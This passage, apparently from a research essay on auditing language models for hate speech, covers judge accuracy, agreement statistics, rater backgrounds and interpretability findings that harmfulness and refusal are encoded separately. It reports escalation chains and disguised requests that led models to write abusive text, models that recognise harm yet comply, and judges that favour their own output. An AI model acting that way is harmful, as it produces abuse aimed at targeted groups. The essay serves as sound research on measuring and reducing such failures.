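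For a bias audit, the differences between groups are more worrying. On the original answers, the judge's F1 was 0.754 for text about Asian people, 0.761 for text about Black people and 0.959 for text about Christians. Part of this range arises because F1 tends to rise with the share of hateful texts. If the judge made errors at its average rates for every group, its F1 would be about 0.90 for Christians, where 61% of answers were hateful, and 0.83 for gay people, where 38% were. This gap is much smaller than the one Becker and colleagues found. Anyone who uses this judge to compare attacks on different groups should check its labels separately for each group.

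Several judges voting together may do better. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) took the majority verdict of three models and found about 94% agreement with people on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses in each language tested. However, the judges had an easier task in one respect, because they were instructed to treat incoherent answers as safe. They also judged harm in general, not only hate, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from voting.

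### Correcting agreement for chance

Some of the judge's agreement with people would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each rater uses each label. In the HateBench comparison, people labelled 46.5% of the answers as hateful and the judge 52.2%. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would be "hate" for 24.2% of answers and both "not hate" for 25.3%, so the raters would agree on 49.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.864 − 0.495) / (1 − 0.495), or about 0.73.

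The same raw agreement can produce very different kappas. In each of these invented cases, two people rate 100 texts and agree on 90:

| Texts each rater flags | Both flag | Neither flags | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 45 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 85 | 82% | 0.44 |
| 95 | 90 | 0 | 90.5% | −0.05 |

The last row resembles an escalation chain. Both raters flag almost everything, and they never agree on which texts are harmless. When Llama labelled Mistral's chains in the study of mental health groups, it marked only about one text in 800 as non-toxic. On such a collection, 99% agreement about toxicity would mean little, and a low kappa wouldn't prove that the raters were careless. Asking raters how severe each text is or whether it calls for violence would be more useful, because their answers would vary more from text to text.

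Shen and colleagues measured agreement among HateBench's original labellers with Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that also works for more than two raters. It was 0.846 overall but varied widely with the model that had written the text. The table sets it beside the later judge's mismatches for five of the six models:

| Source of text | Alpha among human labellers | Mismatches between judge and people |
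|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.961 | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.951 | 6.2% |
| Vicuna | 0.930 | 7.0% |
| Dolly2 | 0.714 | 16.5% |
| OPT | 0.610 | 28.9% |

OPT and Dolly2 wrote longer answers, and smaller models sometimes produced nonsense. People also found these texts hard to label, so many of the judge's apparent errors on them may be cases with no obvious answer.

By contrast, the labellers almost always agreed about GPT-4's text, but the judge still disagreed with them in one case out of six. The most likely reason is the swearing in GPT-4's friendly answers, which also misled Perspective. The comparison is slightly unfair to the judge because the labellers' agreement includes refusals, which are easy to agree on and which GPT-4 wrote often, while the judge's mismatches cover only the remaining answers.

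### Who the raters are

Three researchers who specialise in hate speech labelled the text in HateBench using one definition. Their high agreement shows that trained people can apply a definition consistently, but a broader group might disagree with them.

Several older datasets include information about the raters so that researchers can check whether such disagreement is random or follows the raters' backgrounds and beliefs. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, lists *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), which collected raters' demographic details, racial attitudes, conservatism and beliefs about free speech. It also lists DICES (2023), a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations that records raters' gender, age, ethnicity and education.

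*ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members of the group that a text targets with ratings from outsiders, and finds that the two differ significantly. For content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, outsiders gave higher ratings than members did. For content about Latino people, Mexicans and Muslims, outsiders were about as likely to miss harm that members saw as to see harm where members saw none.

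All of these groups except Latino people are among the most frequent targets in PaLM 2's or Mistral's chains, so adding raters from the targeted groups to an escalation audit would be worthwhile, though it wouldn't necessarily raise the ratings. One member of a group also can't represent the rest. *IYKYK* predicted low agreement even within communities on whether text containing slurs is hate speech, since some people reclaim a slur that others in the same community find offensive no matter who uses it.

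Most hate speech datasets provide too little information to study any of this. According to *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of such datasets, more than half report no demographic details about their annotators, and only six report sexual orientation.

### One correct label or several

Most datasets reduce the raters' opinions to a single label. *Web(er) of Hate* counts 48 that use a simple majority, 27 that use extra annotators, eight that use meetings to settle disagreements and nine that leave out the disputed texts.

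There is a good case for a single label when raters are applying a rule. A filter has to block a text or let it through, and a company that bans comparisons between people and vermin wants everyone to apply the ban the same way. If two raters disagree, one has probably misread the rule or the text, or the rule is badly written. Averaging their answers would hide the problem.

The case for combining ratings into one label or score is weaker when raters report their own reactions. Perspective defines toxicity partly by whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion, and people differ in what would make them leave. If ten people read a remark about Norlanders and only the two Norlanders among them find it threatening, a majority vote labels it harmless. Averages also hide disagreement, since scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as 1, 1, 5 and 5.

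Discarding disputed texts creates a different problem, because the classifier is then tested on the easy cases. Halevy and colleagues made a similar choice in their study of antisemitic incidents, a subject whose definitions are contested. They kept the types of incident that two rival definitions both count as antisemitic and left out reports whose only labels concerned hostility to Israel. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can recognise clear cases, but the scores are little evidence of how it would handle disputed ones.

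Halevy and colleagues also argue that specific labels reduce disagreement, because broad ones like "harmful" or "toxic" leave so much to the rater's judgment. An escalation audit could use specific labels too. Two people who disagree about whether a demand for mass deportation is hateful may still agree that it demands deportation, targets people for their ancestry and doesn't call for killing. A single label would be enough for those factual questions and for explicit calls to kill. For stereotypes and political insults, the auditors should keep every rater's score and publish the spread.

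### Models' verdicts on their own text

Researchers were asking models to label their own output before ChatGPT existed. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) describes giving a model a text it has written and a question, such as whether the text contains a threat, and using its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the verdict. *LLM Self Defense* (2023) reported that a model caught nearly all harmful answers when asked whether generated answers were harmful.

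Newer results suggest that a model can be good at recognising toxic text and still write a lot of it. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, tested small models on labelled sentences from ToxiGen. They then used ToxiGen prompts to get new text from the same models and scored it with Perspective:

| Model | Harmless sentences flagged | Toxic sentences missed | Own outputs scored as toxic | Own outputs after further training |
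|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 0% | 39.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.7% | 9.5% | 33.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.7% | 4.1% | 37.1% | 13.7% |

The contrast between recognising toxic text and writing it is striking, but the two results come from different texts and different sources of labels. The models judged sentences from ToxiGen, while Perspective scored the sentences the models wrote. A model that recognises a toxic sentence from a well-known dataset might not recognise one it wrote itself.

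The last column is better evidence on that point. For this part of the study, each model checked its own text as it wrote, rewrote the sentences it judged toxic, and then trained on the pairs to favour the rewrites. Toxic output fell by 44% to 76%. The models must have correctly identified a fair amount of their own toxic text, or the training would have had few useful examples. It also reduced toxic output more than training on ParaDetox, a human-curated set of toxic sentences and their rewrites.

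Estimates of how often models recognise harm and go ahead anyway vary widely. *Prefix Probing* (2025) reports that the model it examined did so for about 5% of harmful requests. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports rates for open models from 4% in scenarios about human trafficking to 79% in scenarios about surveillance. In *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025), one large Qwen model identified all of the disguised requests as harmful but resisted only 21% of them. Some models also gave safe answers to requests that they had failed to identify as harmful. None of these figures is for hate speech alone, so they cannot be used to predict what an escalation chain would produce.

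Such a gap does not necessarily mean that a model contradicts itself. A model that writes toxic text on request and then, when asked, says the text is toxic has followed both instructions. A translator who renders a hateful speech accurately would also call it hateful. The model contradicts itself only if it says that nobody should write such text on request.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests for that kind of contradiction in actions rather than toxic text. It describes a situation in the third person and asks the model what would be right, then puts the model in the same situation and records what it does. An escalation audit could copy this design by asking a model whether an assistant should carry out a given request, then making that request in a separate conversation. The closest equivalent in the original audit is PaLM 2's occasional warning that stereotypes are harmful, but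 the model volunteered this in only a minority of its texts and was not asked to judge the rest.

Telling a model who produced the material can also change its ratings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. Without labels saying who had chosen the ingredients, the judges showed no general preference for their own choices once the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges that gave mostly two neighbouring scores. Sets labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher on average than sets labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

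The same shift may not apply to toxicity, but it is a reason to ask for verdicts in a fresh conversation that doesn't identify the author. It also slightly eases one worry about the original audit, in which Mistral helped judge Holocaust texts that included its own. If Mistral couldn't identify its own texts, favouritism is less likely to have affected the result.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

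Research on models' internal workings offers a possible explanation for why recognizing harm and refusing a request don't always go together. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for harmful requests, subtract the average for harmless ones, and treat the result as a "direction" that represents harmfulness. They can find a refusal direction the same way, by comparing requests the model refuses with those it accepts.

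Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at two points in the input to three open models. At the end of the user's request, harmful requests that the models later accepted resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the full input, just before the answer began, they resembled harmless requests that the models accepted. The reverse held for harmless requests that the models wrongly refused, so the signal for harm was often correct even when the models misjudged whether to answer.

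Zhao and colleagues altered the activations to test whether the two directions do different things, since a resemblance alone doesn't show this. They gave the models a harmless request and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. This wording helps distinguish the directions because "No" means "harmless" here but might also begin a refusal. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", while adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", as if the request had become dangerous.

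Representing harm and refusing are still connected. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at the most effective layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests. The effect was much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen2, so the link seems to depend on the model.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, asks whether refusal also draws on a model's broader representation of right and wrong. In OLMo 3, an open model with published versions from different stages of training, the moral representation had almost reached its final form by the end of pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. The refusal direction came later, and its cosine similarity to its closest match in the pretrained model was 0.155. The figure for the moral representation was 0.757, since later training shifted it but didn't rebuild it.

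This could explain how a model can label abuse accurately and still write it. The model would learn to recognise abuse from a vast amount of ordinary text, but learn to refuse from much narrower training. To test the connection between the two, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo 3's activations between the requests in each of 42 matched pairs. About three quarters of what drove the refusals lay outside the moral representation.

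That experiment covered one model, and a broader comparison gave mixed results. Llama 3.1's refusals seemed to draw on wider moral content, the evidence for Qwen2.5 was unclear, and GPT-OSS's reasoning could lead it either to refuse or to comply. A related study of AI agents, *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026), found in three model architectures that the internal variables controlling a stated safety judgement only weakly controlled the choice of action.

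Zhao and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson studied requests rather than text the models had written. In an escalation chain, each request after the first includes the model's previous answer. Researchers could therefore track the harmfulness and refusal signals through a chain on Mistral 7B, whose files are public. If the harmfulness signal rose with each step while the refusal signal stayed flat, the model would be recognizing the abuse without refusing it. If both stayed flat, the model would be failing to recognize the abuse, and training it to act on its own verdicts wouldn't help.
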